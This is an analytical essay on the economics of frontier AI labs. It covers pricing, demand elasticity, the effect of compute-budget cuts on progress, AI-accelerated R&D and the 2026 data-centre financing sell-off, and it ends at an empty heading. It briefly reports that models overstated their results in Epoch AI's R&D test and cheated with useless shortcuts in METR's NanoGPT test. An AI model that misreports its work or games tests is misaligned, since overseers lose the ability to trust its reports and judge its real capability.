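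Chip rents would probably fall if investors pulled out, since labs bid for chips partly with investors' money. If the labs cut back on research, which takes up most of Anthropic's computing, they would need fewer chips, and the owners of idle chips would have to lower their rents or earn nothing. A lab without investors would need to earn more from each token, but each token would also cost less to produce.

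### Charging more later

Some companies sell below cost to win customers and plan to recoup the loss by raising prices later. Recoupment works only if rivals leave the market and can't easily return, or if customers would find it hard or expensive to leave. Since the Brooke Group case of 1993, US courts have required anyone who accuses a company of predatory pricing to show that it priced below cost and had a realistic prospect of recouping the loss.

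An AI lab can also recoup early losses if its costs fall. If a lab charges $1 for tokens that cost $2 to produce, and better methods cut that cost by two-thirds within a year, it then makes about 33 cents on the same tokens without raising the price. But its rivals' costs fall as well, and by then many customers want a newer model.

Companies have occasionally raised the price of a model once customers had adopted it. Zhang and colleagues found two important cases, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash in July 2025 and DeepSeek V4 Flash in August 2026. Both had launched at promotional prices. Anthropic had also planned to raise the price of Sonnet 5 after a promotional launch, but it made the launch price permanent.

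Customers don't seem very locked in. On OpenRouter, a leading model's share of revenue halves within 12 weeks, and newer models from rival companies take about four-fifths of what it loses. Developers there can switch models by changing a single line of text, and Fradkin (2025) found in *Demand for LLMs* that many apps use several at once. OpenRouter attracts customers who want to be able to switch, so these figures overstate how readily customers switch across the whole market. A bank that has spent months testing one model will move more slowly. The type of use also matters, since a leading model's share halves in nine weeks for programming but takes about seven months for role-play. Still, Kharazian says that even ordinary businesses' spending is "not particularly sticky" and that a new model can shift billions of dollars from one lab to another.

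#### The comparison with Uber

Uber lost about $32.5 billion before 2023, its first year of operating profit. By then it had much less competition than when it started. It had sold its businesses in China and South-East Asia to local rivals in return for shares, and Lyft was its only large competitor in the United States. Ride services also get harder to challenge as they grow, because more drivers mean shorter waits for passengers.

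The labs are in a weaker position than Uber to raise prices, because a developer gets little direct benefit from other people using the same model and new rivals are still arriving. In October 2026, 6.3% of Ramp's businesses paid SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models, up from 4.1% a month earlier. The labs' advantage is that their costs fall about threefold a year, much faster than the cost of a driver's time.

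OpenAI has already lost more than Uber did in all those years. Its operating loss for 2025 and its adjusted losses for the second and third quarters of 2026 total about $42 billion. OpenAI spent much of that money on research, whereas Uber spent heavily on discounts for riders and bonuses for drivers.

#### Whether open-weight models limit prices

A lab that raised its prices sharply would lose some customers to hosts of open-weight models. In early 2025, DeepSeek undercut OpenAI by offering its open-weight reasoning model R1 at $0.55 per million input tokens, compared with $15 for OpenAI's o1. Du infers that o1's price reflected market power rather than cost, but that follows only if R1's price covered DeepSeek's own costs.

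The labs can still charge several times as much as the companies that host open models. A lab can charge at most roughly the price of the open alternative plus the premium its customers will pay for a better model. If open models catch up, that premium shrinks.

Nobody can withdraw a model that thousands of people have already downloaded, so today's open models would keep limiting the price of today's capabilities. Future open models are less certain. Peterson points out that companies may stop releasing their models openly, especially once they get close to the leaders. Many of these companies also depend on outside money. If open releases stopped while a few rich labs kept improving their models, those labs could charge more and more for the capabilities that open models lack.

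Investors are counting on high margins that last. Peterson calculated what OpenAI and Anthropic would have to earn to justify their spring 2026 valuations of $852 billion and $965 billion. If investors want a 10% annual return and the companies eventually keep 40% of revenue as cash, the companies need combined revenue of $733 billion a year within ten years. If investors want 15% and the companies keep 25%, that figure rises to $2.79 trillion. In the second case, about three-quarters of the companies' value comes from cash they earn after the tenth year, so permanent price competition would hurt investors more than a few extra years of losses would.

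### Where customers started paying for what they used

Several companies ended cheap access for heavy users in 2026. GitHub's coding assistant Copilot, which has millions of users, switched to usage-based billing to make the business sustainable, and the bills shocked heavy users, according to Axios' *Revenge of the AI bubble* (2026). A lab can also raise the price per token by lowering a subscription's usage limit while keeping the fee the same. Halving the limit doubles that price for anyone who uses the full allowance.

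Uber spent its annual budget for Anthropic's coding tool in four months and then capped employees' use of it. Its president, Andrew Macdonald, said it was hard to connect the spending with more useful features for customers. Microsoft cancelled subscriptions to the same tool. The consulting firm Bain surveyed 951 large companies and found that AI had saved them much less than they had projected, though most still planned to spend more.

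These cases may not be typical. *TokenBudgeting* (Huang, Brookhart and Patel, 2026) describes conversations between SemiAnalysis and more than 50 business customers. Most companies now had token budgets, but Huang and colleagues thought reports of cutbacks at firms like Meta and Uber were overstated, and blamed poor incentives that they didn't find elsewhere. Businesses' average monthly spending on tokens had risen 13-fold the year before, according to Ramp's *The tokenmaxxing comedown*, so budgets were a predictable reaction.

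US government agencies have yet to face the change because they signed introductory AI contracts for $1 in 2025. Those contracts move to commercial prices through 2027 (Blake, 2026, *Federal AI Contracts Face Higher Costs as Subsidies End*). The consulting firm McKinsey advises agencies to budget at commercial prices now and set firm spending limits. It estimates that agents use 5 to 30 times as many tokens per task as a chatbot uses to answer a simple question, so an agency that adopts agents as its contract ends would face higher prices and higher token use at the same time.

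Businesses mostly reacted to higher bills by setting limits and choosing cheaper models. Few gave up AI, and the share of Ramp's business customers paying for it rose to 56.8% in October. But the labs were cutting token prices during the same months, so this is weak evidence of what customers would do if all prices rose together.

### How demand responds to price

Economists measure how demand responds to price with the price elasticity of demand, the percentage change in use for each 1% rise in price. Zhang and colleagues estimate about –0.7 for a typical model on OpenRouter, which means that a 10% price rise goes with about 7% less use. They compared expensive models with cheap ones of similar measured capability, because they couldn't find price changes that would isolate the effect of price. If expensive models have advantages that benchmarks miss, the estimate understates how sensitive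 customers are to price. When they looked only at models whose price changed, they got –0.36, with a large margin of error.

For open-weight models that several hosts sell, *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) includes an estimated price elasticity of demand of –1.11, meaning that a 1% higher price goes with about 1.1% less demand. That is a modest response, given that customers can get the same model elsewhere. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, also found that overall demand responds little to price. Companies with critical tasks keep paying for expensive models, while hobbyists and developers processing large volumes look for cheap ones.

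In Ramp's data, businesses' spending on AI rose 1.65% in October while the price per token fell by about 21%, so they used roughly 29% more tokens. If lower prices caused all of that growth, the price elasticity of demand was about –1.1. But usage was already growing, so the response to price was probably weaker. On Vercel, total spending kept rising as token prices fell to 43% of their April level, according to Woolf.

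These estimates make a large difference to whether OpenAI could cover its costs by raising prices. On the earlier estimate for the third quarter of 2026, it had $10 billion of revenue and spent $6.7 billion on inference and $14.2 billion on everything else. If OpenAI multiplies all its prices by *p* and the elasticity is –*e*, it breaks even when:

**$10 billion × *p*^(1 – *e*) = $14.2 billion + $6.7 billion × *p*^(–*e*)**

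| Elasticity | Prices needed | Change in tokens sold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (nobody uses less) | 2.1 times as high | None |
| –0.36 | 2.7 times | –30% |
| –0.7 | 5.1 times | –68% |
| –1 or stronger | No price is high enough | – |

The table is only an illustration. It applies estimates from small price differences to very large increases, though Anthropic would have needed an increase of only about 3%. The estimates are based on developers, but OpenAI also has many subscribers and free users. The estimates also include customers who switch to a rival. If every lab lost its funding and raised prices together, customers would have fewer alternatives, and each lab would lose less business than the table suggests.

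An elasticity between 0 and –1 is also hard to reconcile with the labs' price cuts. At that level, a lab that raised its prices would take in more money and have fewer tokens to serve. Either customers are more sensitive to price than estimated, or the labs are giving up profit now to win market share.

### Paying more and losing the best models

Higher prices would be a temporary setback for someone who only needs today's capabilities. If the price of reaching a given benchmark score keeps falling fivefold a year, that decline would cancel out a doubling of prices in about five months. At the rate that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to better methods alone, it would take seven or eight months. It would take longer if less research slowed efficiency improvements.

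People who need the best model could lose much more. Its cost per task has been rising, and Gundlach and colleagues warn that access may become concentrated among users and organisations with large budgets. How much people who don't need the best model would lose depends on the task. On the science benchmark, models improve about half as fast when cost is held constant. On competition mathematics, a 10-cent budget buys the performance that a $1 budget bought about three months earlier.

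Many businesses already do without the most expensive models. Ramp described the uptake of Fable 5 as mediocre. In *Cracks in the AI Thesis*, Kharazian thought actual uptake was probably even lower, because the estimate came from customers who were more technical than average. In October 2026, the median business on Ramp spent $16.32 per employee on AI, while the median among the top 1% of spenders was $10,200.

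## How much progress slows when computing budgets stop growing

Without investors' money, Anthropic's sales could still pay for its computing to grow about 2.4-fold a year, which is slower than it grows now. A lab whose sales only just covered its costs would have to freeze its computing budget, and OpenAI would have to cut its budget deeply.

Suppose that Quill, the small lab from earlier, has 100 chips for research and has been tripling that number every year.

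| What happens to Quill's budget | This year | Next year | The year after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth continues | 100 | 300 | 900 |
| Growth halves | 100 | 173 | 300 |
| Freeze | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Cut to two-fifths | 40 | 40 | 40 |

Halving the growth rate means that Quill takes two years instead of one to triple its chips, multiplying them by 1.73 each year. Quill can keep training models in all four cases, even after the cut, because it still has chips. The cases differ in how fast the models improve.

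Two common measures of AI progress are the time horizon and effective compute. The time horizon is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that a model completes 50% of the time. Effective compute is training computation multiplied by the efficiency of the methods used, so doubling both quadruples it.

### Slower growth

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, conclude that if computing grows half as fast, time horizons also grow half as fast. They start from two equations. The first is:

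**Y = F(A × C)**

Y is the time horizon, C is the computing used for training, and A is the efficiency of the methods. F is whatever function turns effective compute into a time horizon. The second equation describes how methods improve:

**dA/dt ∝ A^(1 – b) × E^a**

E is the computing used for experiments. The exponent *a* measures how much research speeds up with additional experiments, and *b* measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to E^a ÷ A^b.

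The result follows in three steps:

1. If 1% more effective compute lengthens the horizon by *c*%, then the horizon grows at *c* times the combined growth rate of C and A.
2. Methods improve at a steady rate only when E^a and A^b grow equally fast. If E^a grows faster, A speeds up until A^b catches up. The growth rate of A therefore settles at *a*/*b* times the growth rate of E, usually within months.
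3. If a lab always splits its R&D compute between training and experiments in the same way, C and E grow at the same rate as the total. The horizon then grows at *c* × (1 + *a*/*b*) times that rate.

As long as *c* stays the same, halving the growth of computing halves the growth of the horizon. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that *c* is about 0.45, and a separate estimate of *a*/*b* for OpenAI is about 0.95. With those values, a tenfold increase in R&D compute lengthens the horizon almost eightfold. This is similar to OpenAI's record from 2018 to 2025, when computing and horizons grew at nearly the same rate.

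Whitfill and colleagues tested whether *c* is constant using two families of open-weight models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Each developer used much the same methods for every model in its family but different amounts of computing. If *c* is constant, a graph of horizon against computing should be a straight line on logarithmic scales, with the same slope for both families. After they allowed each combination of family and benchmark its own starting level, a single slope explained 90.6% of the remaining variation.

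The line flattened somewhat for the largest models, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same text. The larger models therefore had less text per parameter, and the sizes differed in how efficiently they used computing. When Whitfill and colleagues adjusted for this, R² rose to 0.949.

This is decent evidence for the first equation, but it comes from only two model families, and most of the horizons were inferred from benchmark scores. It doesn't test the second equation, because comparing models built with the same methods can't show how labs find better methods.

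#### What slower growth would delay

Whitfill and colleagues applied their result to OpenAI's 2025 spending projections, in which computing grows at about its old rate until 2028 and more slowly after that. Under those projections, a model with a one-month horizon arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and one with a one-month horizon at 80% reliability arrives seven years late. Later milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown begins.

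The delays could be even longer. When Whitfill and colleagues let *c* fall as computing grows, the equation fitted the Llama and Qwen data slightly better, and the delay in reaching a one-week horizon rose from two years to seven.

Their projected dates are already outdated because AI has improved much faster than the trend they used. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that horizons now double about every 3.6 months and that the best public models reach 27 hours on new, harder tasks. A horizon of one month of full-time work, about 167 hours, is 2.6 doublings away. The table shows how long those doublings would take if R&D compute has been growing fourfold a year and its growth slows.

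| Growth of R&D compute | Horizon doubles every | Time from 27 to 167 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times a year | 3.6 months | 9.5 months |
| 2.4 times a year | 5.7 months | 15 months |
| 2 times a year (half the growth rate) | 7.2 months | 19 months |

If growth halved in November 2026, one-month horizons would arrive in mid-2028 instead of September 2027. If growth instead slowed to what Anthropic could pay for from sales, the delay would be about half a year.

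These dates depend on how METR measures horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that doubling times change by less than 10% when the human data are handled in different ways, but that a systematic error in the human completion times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. If today's horizon were actually 12 hours instead of 27, the current trend would reach a one-month horizon about four months later.

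Increasing the time horizon by the same multiple isn't equally difficult at every length either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models, and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Some of the growth up to 2025 was therefore easier than it looked, and the same increase in computing might have lengthened the horizon less if models had started with longer tasks.

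#### Horizons have outgrown computing

Progress since 2025 is also a problem for the theory itself. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, horizons grow tenfold a year, compared with about 3.3-fold for the seven-month doubling time that Whitfill and colleagues used. If horizons still grew at about the same rate as R&D compute, that compute would now have to be growing roughly tenfold a year.

Computing probably isn't growing that fast. According to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure has grown about fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. A dollar buys somewhat more computing each year, but not nearly enough to make up the difference.

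One explanation is that labs moved computing to the uses that improved their models most. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and learns from whether it succeeds. This works well for coding and mathematics because a computer can check the answers. Labs could expand reinforcement learning very quickly at first because it used only a small part of their computing. Epoch AI found that capabilities began improving faster around the time reasoning models arrived, mainly in programming and mathematics.

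A lab can only shift its computing towards reinforcement learning like this once. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, estimated that time horizons were growing tenfold a year and predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of computing budgets. By November 2026, horizons were still growing at that rate. If the slowdown comes while computing growth is also slowing, progress could slow by more than half.

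The other explanation is that AI has started to speed up research. In that case, progress depends less on computing budgets than the equations imply.

### A freeze

If computing budgets stopped growing, AI progress would continue but get slower and slower. Training runs would stop getting bigger, which would immediately remove about half the growth in effective compute. Methods would keep improving, but labs could no longer run more experiments each year to make up for ideas getting harder to find.

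How quickly progress fades depends on *b*. If *b* is 1, doubling the efficiency of methods doubles the research needed for the next improvement of the same size. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that methods were improving about 3.5-fold a year, though anything from 2-fold to 37-fold would fit their data. If *b* is 1 and methods are improving 3.5-fold a year when the freeze starts, the time horizon at first grows about half as fast as it did before the freeze, then about a fifth as fast after one year and about a seventh as fast after two.

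Barnett (2025) is more optimistic about what labs could discover with limited computing. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* estimates how much computing it took to develop each of 36 improvements to training methods used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. It concludes that caps on computing alone probably wouldn't slow this kind of innovation much.

But for the improvements that needed a lot of computing, the amount they needed doubled every year, so more of them would exceed a fixed budget over time. A list of successful ideas may also understate how much computing it takes to find them, because labs spend computing on many ideas that fail.

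### A cut

A lab whose R&D compute is cut tenfold keeps the models it has already trained, so its capability doesn't fall tenfold. It can continue training its best model, though more slowly. But a better training method helps only with the training the lab does from then on.

One way to handle both points is to treat a lab's capability as the running total of its effective training compute, which is each year's training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the lab's methods at the time. If the lab's R&D compute falls to a tenth, it adds a tenth as much to the total, so progress immediately slows tenfold. Progress then partly recovers, because better methods make each year's addition larger relative to the slowly growing total.

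Comparing two labs with fixed computing budgets shows how much the pace of progress recovers. One lab keeps its full budget, and the other has 1/*k* of it. Once the initial shock has passed, the smaller lab progresses *N* times more slowly than the larger one did at the same level of capability.

1. The smaller lab runs fewer experiments, which slows its research by a factor of *k*^*a*.
2. Its total grows 1/*N* as fast, using 1/*k* of the training compute. Its methods must therefore be *k*/*N* times as efficient as the larger lab's were at that level.
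3. Because its methods are already better, further improvements are harder to find, by a factor of (*k*/*N*)^*b*.

Multiplying the two effects gives *N* = *k*^*a* × (*k*/*N*)^*b*, and solving for *N* gives:

**N = k^((a + b) ÷ (1 + b))**

A tenfold cut slows progress almost tenfold if ideas very quickly get harder to find (a large *b*). If they hardly get harder to find, progress slows only as much as research does.

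Simulations based on the AI Futures Project's forecasting model give a median slowdown of about sixfold for a tenfold cut, with an 80% interval from 3.5 to 8. An *a* of 0.56 and a *b* of 1 would give the median. Most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing how fast methods are improving today. The value of *a* is also uncertain because it comes from polling AI researchers.

The formula converts these results into slowdowns for smaller cuts.

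| R&D compute after the cut | Low estimate | Median | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 1.5 times slower | 1.7 times | 1.9 times |
| Two-fifths | 1.6 times | 2.0 times | 2.3 times |
| 23% | 2.2 times | 3.1 times | 3.8 times |
| One tenth | 3.5 times | 6 times | 8 times |

A lab that cut its R&D compute to two-fifths of its current level would progress about half as fast as it would with a frozen budget. If OpenAI had to live on its sales and cut all spending except inference in equal proportion, it would keep 23% of its R&D compute and progress about a third as fast.

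All of these slowdowns are relative to progress under a freeze, which would already be much slower than progress under today's growth. Compared with today's pace, a cut to two-fifths would therefore slow progress by much more than half.

The true effect could be smaller or larger than the table shows. If the cut came about two years before AI could fully automate coding, the median for a tenfold cut would be closer to fivefold, because human researchers would still be doing more of the work. Chips might also be cheaper to rent after a crash, so two-fifths of the budget could buy more than two-fifths of the computing. But the calculation assumes a lab can always keep improving its existing model. If a new design required starting over, a small budget would be a much bigger handicap.

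### Whether computing or labour limits research

If researchers limit progress more than computing does, a lab could lose much of its computing and still make good progress. Whitfill and colleagues tested this by adding research staff to their second equation and giving staff about two-thirds of the weight. If OpenAI's staff kept growing 1.6-fold a year while the growth of computing halved, horizons would grow about 45% more slowly, compared with 50% when they ignored staff. The difference is small because staff numbers grow much more slowly than computing.

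AI could add research labour much faster than hiring can. The same equation implies that if AI multiplied effective labour by ten every year, halving the growth of computing would slow the growth of horizons by only a little over a quarter. Progress would also be about 1.6 times as fast as with hiring alone, close to the factor of 1.7 that the AI Futures Project inferred for Anthropic.

#### Anthropic's faster progress

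METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's pace has doubled and that AI probably caused most of the increase. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR investigated for 11 weeks, examining internal data on released and unreleased models, training compute, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewing about 15 employees. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration.

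The size of the acceleration is much less certain. Lorica reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the benchmark analysis, and that it drops to 1.4 times when other labs' models are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check it.

Unreleased models account for part of the estimate. Anthropic's internal models make it hard to believe that there was one jump, with a model called Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement) that someone looking only at the company's public models could argue this.

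If AI has doubled the pace, it must have sped up the researchers by far more than that. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

- Progress comes from more training compute and from better methods. If each used to provide half of it and only methods have sped up, they must improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.
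- Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and the number of experiments stays the same, labour has to rise by the square of that figure, or four to nine times.
- Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the boost has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. Cotra guesses that it is now about tenfold.

Anthropic's staff informally report a boost of about 12 times. An earlier METR (2026) note estimated a boost of 2.8 times, based on coding alone. Anthropic's researchers were producing eight times as much code, and if they had previously spent half their time coding, a standard economic formula puts the boost at the square root of eight. This assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old.

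Cotra's calculation makes computing look very important. If doubling the pace of progress takes ten times the labour, adding labour without running more experiments is a weak substitute for computing.

#### How much credit computing deserves

Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that METR overstates AI's contribution to that acceleration. METR ruled out training compute as the cause, but labs also use compute for experiments. When AI helps researchers produce more ideas, a sensible lab will buy more compute to test them.

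Tadepalli uses a formula in which progress in methods is proportional to labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45. If a lab raises both inputs by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the speed-up. METR credits AI with 80% of Anthropic's acceleration. Splitting that 80% in the same proportions attributes about 44% of the acceleration to AI and about 36% to computing.

The 44% estimate of AI's share of the acceleration depends on how easily Anthropic can get more computing. If each additional chip costs more than the last, a lab will buy fewer chips for each new idea, and AI's share will be higher. Anthropic was paying a lot extra for short-term computing in the third quarter of 2026, so each additional chip probably did cost more. AI's share may therefore be above 44%, but some of the acceleration that METR credits to AI still probably came from a growing computing budget.

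A funding shock would then slow the growth of training runs and leave AI-assisted researchers unable to test all their ideas. AI agents also run on chips, so cutting R&D compute would reduce the supply of AI labour unless the lab took chips away from experiments. According to Lorica, METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But METR was looking at a company whose computing was growing about fourfold a year, so its finding is weak evidence about a company with a frozen budget.

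#### A different result at Google DeepMind

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that AI had not significantly sped up its own progress, although AI wrote most of the company's production code. The company's internal index of AI capabilities had kept rising at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, and the company attributed this to more computing and organisational investment, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026).

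This fits the view that computing is the bottleneck, because code became much easier to produce and progress didn't speed up. But Google DeepMind may simply have been behind Anthropic in using AI for research. By late November Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, was calling AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). His remark is less informative than the October figures, but the change in tone after a few weeks suggests that the October result may not last.

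#### Getting more from each experiment

AI could make computing less of a bottleneck by choosing better experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested this in *TasteVal*, using eight open-ended AI research tasks. To separate research judgement from programming skill, they had an AI model or a human expert choose the experiments and draw the conclusions, while the same coding agent ran the experiments for all of them.

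Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computing 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task from a group of 24 recruited experts. AI's efficiency on these tasks had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

On tasks like these, Opus 5.5 could match the best experts with 43% of their computing. For experiments, that would roughly make up for a cut in computing to two-fifths of its previous level. It would not make up for smaller training runs, and a lab that already uses AI to choose its experiments already has this benefit. But if efficiency kept doubling every three months, a lab with a frozen budget could learn much more each year from the same chips.

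AI has done much worse at inventing new methods. Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026) describes a test in which two models tried to match a recent human-developed training method they had never seen. After they spent thousands of dollars on experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew about the method, so their results are weak evidence of whether they could have invented it.

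METR had similar results when it tested older models, including GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, on speeding up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. According to The Decoder, the models were worth using only up to a few thousand dollars of spending, compared with an estimated $250,000 of human effort on the same problem. One expert admired an optimisation by GPT-5.5 but thought most of the others were just adjustments to settings. The models cheated several times, using shortcuts that would have been useless in practice.

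AI models' judgement is weak on other work too. In METR's November update, the models designed new tests of AI, but METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

AI already seems to help labs write code and choose experiments, but there is much less evidence that it can produce the major new ideas that would let a lab get by with much less computing. Halving the growth of R&D compute today would probably slow progress by between a quarter and a half, and the slowdown would be as small as a quarter only if AI kept adding research labour very quickly.

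### Limits that money can't remove quickly

Epoch AI argued in 2025 that computing might grow more slowly even if investors stayed generous. Nobody knows how much a far larger computing budget would earn, so investors prefer to pay for one expansion, see how the resulting products sell, and then decide on the next. Each round takes longer as the projects get bigger.

| Way of getting more computing | Investment | Typical wait |
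|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build an advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Epoch AI's best guess was that the wait for new computing capacity grows by about a year for every tenfold increase in capacity. At the time, OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of computing capacity, and that amount was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, it would have reached a trillion dollars' worth around 2030. Longer waits would delay that to about 2035.

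Companies can sometimes build much faster. xAI finished its Colossus data centre in 122 days, while a project of that size would normally take one to two years. Developers can also apply for permits before they have funding. Better evidence about what AI is worth could persuade investors to pay for the next expansion before the last one has earned anything. Epoch AI thought a tenfold increase might add as little as four months to the wait, but still expected a slowdown.

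Anthropic's spending on computing has not slowed. It spent about $6.8 billion on inference and R&D compute in 2025, and by the third quarter of 2026 its spending on computing and infrastructure had reached a rate of nearly $40 billion a year. Some of that increase reflects higher prices for short-term computing.

The leading labs can also grow faster than the world's supply for a while by taking computing from other uses. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in the year to November 2026. Epoch AI estimates in a separate analysis that the labs with the most computing still use less than half of the total. If they used 40% and quadrupled their computing every year while the total grew 2.6-fold, they would need all of it in about two years. If they only tripled their computing each year, this would take about six years.

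After that, their computing could grow no faster than the world's supply, however much money they had. With that supply growing 2.6-fold a year, Anthropic would lose little by relying on its sales, which could pay for 2.4-fold growth. By Whitfill and colleagues' rule, its models' time horizons would grow only about 8% more slowly. But the world's supply grows that fast only because investors, lenders and large technology companies keep paying for new chips and data centres. If they all stopped, supply would grow more slowly, and even a lab with healthy sales might struggle to buy more computing.

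## What would remain after a funding collapse

A fall in AI share prices reduces investment only if the companies building data centres can't raise more money or stop believing that new data centres will pay off. Between October and early December 2026, AI shares dropped sharply, while forecasts of the largest companies' 2027 spending hardly changed.

### How a crash spreads to investment

A fall in share prices first affects companies that pay for data centres by selling shares. In June 2026 Alphabet was raising $80 billion this way, as Veiga (2026) reports in *AI stock slump raises the question if investors are just taking profits*. If Alphabet's share price fell by a fifth before such a sale, the company would have to issue 25% more shares to raise the same amount. Alphabet could tolerate that, but a company that hasn't listed yet may find no buyers. SB Energy, which SoftBank controls,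 needs $174 billion to fulfil its contracts, mostly with OpenAI, and hasn't finished any data centres. Its stock-market listing is on hold, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI: The $10 Trillion AI Build Meets Its Bankers*.

Nervous lenders can also charge enough interest to make a project unprofitable before anyone starts building. Suppose a data centre costs $1 billion and earns $120 million a year before interest. If the developer borrows the whole sum at 8%, it pays $80 million a year in interest and keeps $40 million, but at 12% it pays the full $120 million in interest.

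Some borrowers are already close to that point. CleanSpark, a bitcoin miner that is building a data centre for Meta, borrowed $2.3 billion at 7.875% in autumn 2026, and investors paid 98.5 cents for each dollar of its bonds (董, in *银行撤退、债券折价，AI建设潮的钱不好借了*). CoreWeave is the best known of the neoclouds, newer companies that borrow heavily to build AI data centres and rent out the chips. One of its bonds traded at a yield above 15%.

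Cancelled contracts spread the trouble to data centre operators. CoreWeave leases data centres for 15 years or more, but its customers, including OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, commit for shorter periods. If a customer leaves, CoreWeave still owes the rent. Nscale, a British neocloud, has a $45 billion contract that Anthropic may be able to end if Nscale can't fund a site in West Virginia or finishes it late (정 (2026), in *美 AI 데이터센터 건설 차질 늘어⋯전력난·자금 부담 탓*). The contract was supposed to reassure lenders, but Nscale could lose it if they hesitate to fund the site.

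The Bank of England worries about these connections. It calls the financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and puts the total exposure of six large technology companies at just over $4 trillion, including debt, leases, guarantees and promised purchases (Faisal, 2026, *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress*).

In 2026 lenders seem to have become nervous before shareholders did. Parekh reports that AI companies worldwide issued $113 billion of debt in June and only $23 billion in September, yet the Nasdaq index reached a record in October. Monthly totals are erratic because one deal can be worth tens of billions of dollars, but by then bond buyers were also demanding better terms.

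### The sell-off of late 2026

On October 30, the companies in the Nasdaq 100 index lost more than $1 trillion of market value, partly because of worries about AI spending, according to *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). A bigger fall came on November 5, when the broader Nasdaq Composite lost 5.5% and ended about 12% below its October record. Two days earlier, US voters in the midterm elections had backed candidates and ballot measures that would restrict data centres (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*).

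A month later, on December 4, the index stood at 24,187, according to Xinhua, half a percent below its level after the November fall. The total decline was still well short of the crash Mowshowitz had in mind, a 20% fall lasting six months. Chip makers did worse, with the main index of chip shares losing a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.

| Plan or forecast | Earlier | Latest |
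|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft's own plans for 2026 | $720–745 billion (July) | $720–740 billion (October) |
| Year in which spending growth peaks, according to the analyst Dan Ives | 2028 or 2029 | 2027 (November) |
| Neoclouds' spending in 2027–2030, according to Bloomberg Intelligence | $1.27 trillion | $755 billion (December) |

The four companies made their plans before the November fall, so the plans don't show how they reacted to it. But shares were already dropping, and *Wall Street jitters deepen on doubts over AI spending* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon all signalled they would keep spending. Microsoft lowered its 2026 figure by $5 billion, but Fitzgerald attributes this to suppliers delivering late.

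After tech stocks fell in November, Ives still expected the big technology companies to spend well over $1 trillion in 2027 (Oreskovic, 2026, *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid*). On December 1, the credit-rating agency Moody's also forecast 2027 spending of more than $1 trillion, counting Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta, Oracle and CoreWeave (金融界's *穆迪预计美五大云厂商及CoreWeave明年资本支出超1万亿美元*, 2026).

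Ives thinks developers will drop at least a tenth of the 800–1,000 AI data centres planned in the United States. Bloomberg Intelligence also cut its forecasts for Microsoft by 11% and Amazon by 2%, and expects spending growth at neoclouds and large cloud companies to slow from about 40% in 2027 to 7–9% in 2028 (何, 2026, *新型態雲端資本支出預測大砍近四成 AI資料中心擴建腳步放緩*). These are analysts' guesses, and they reflect permit and construction problems as well as expensive borrowing.

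Even the neoclouds still have backers. CoreWeave announced another $3 billion from the trading firm Jane Street on the day neocloud shares fell over the new forecast (中财网's *AI资本支出预期大幅下调 新云股集体承压*, 2026).

### What would survive, and for how long

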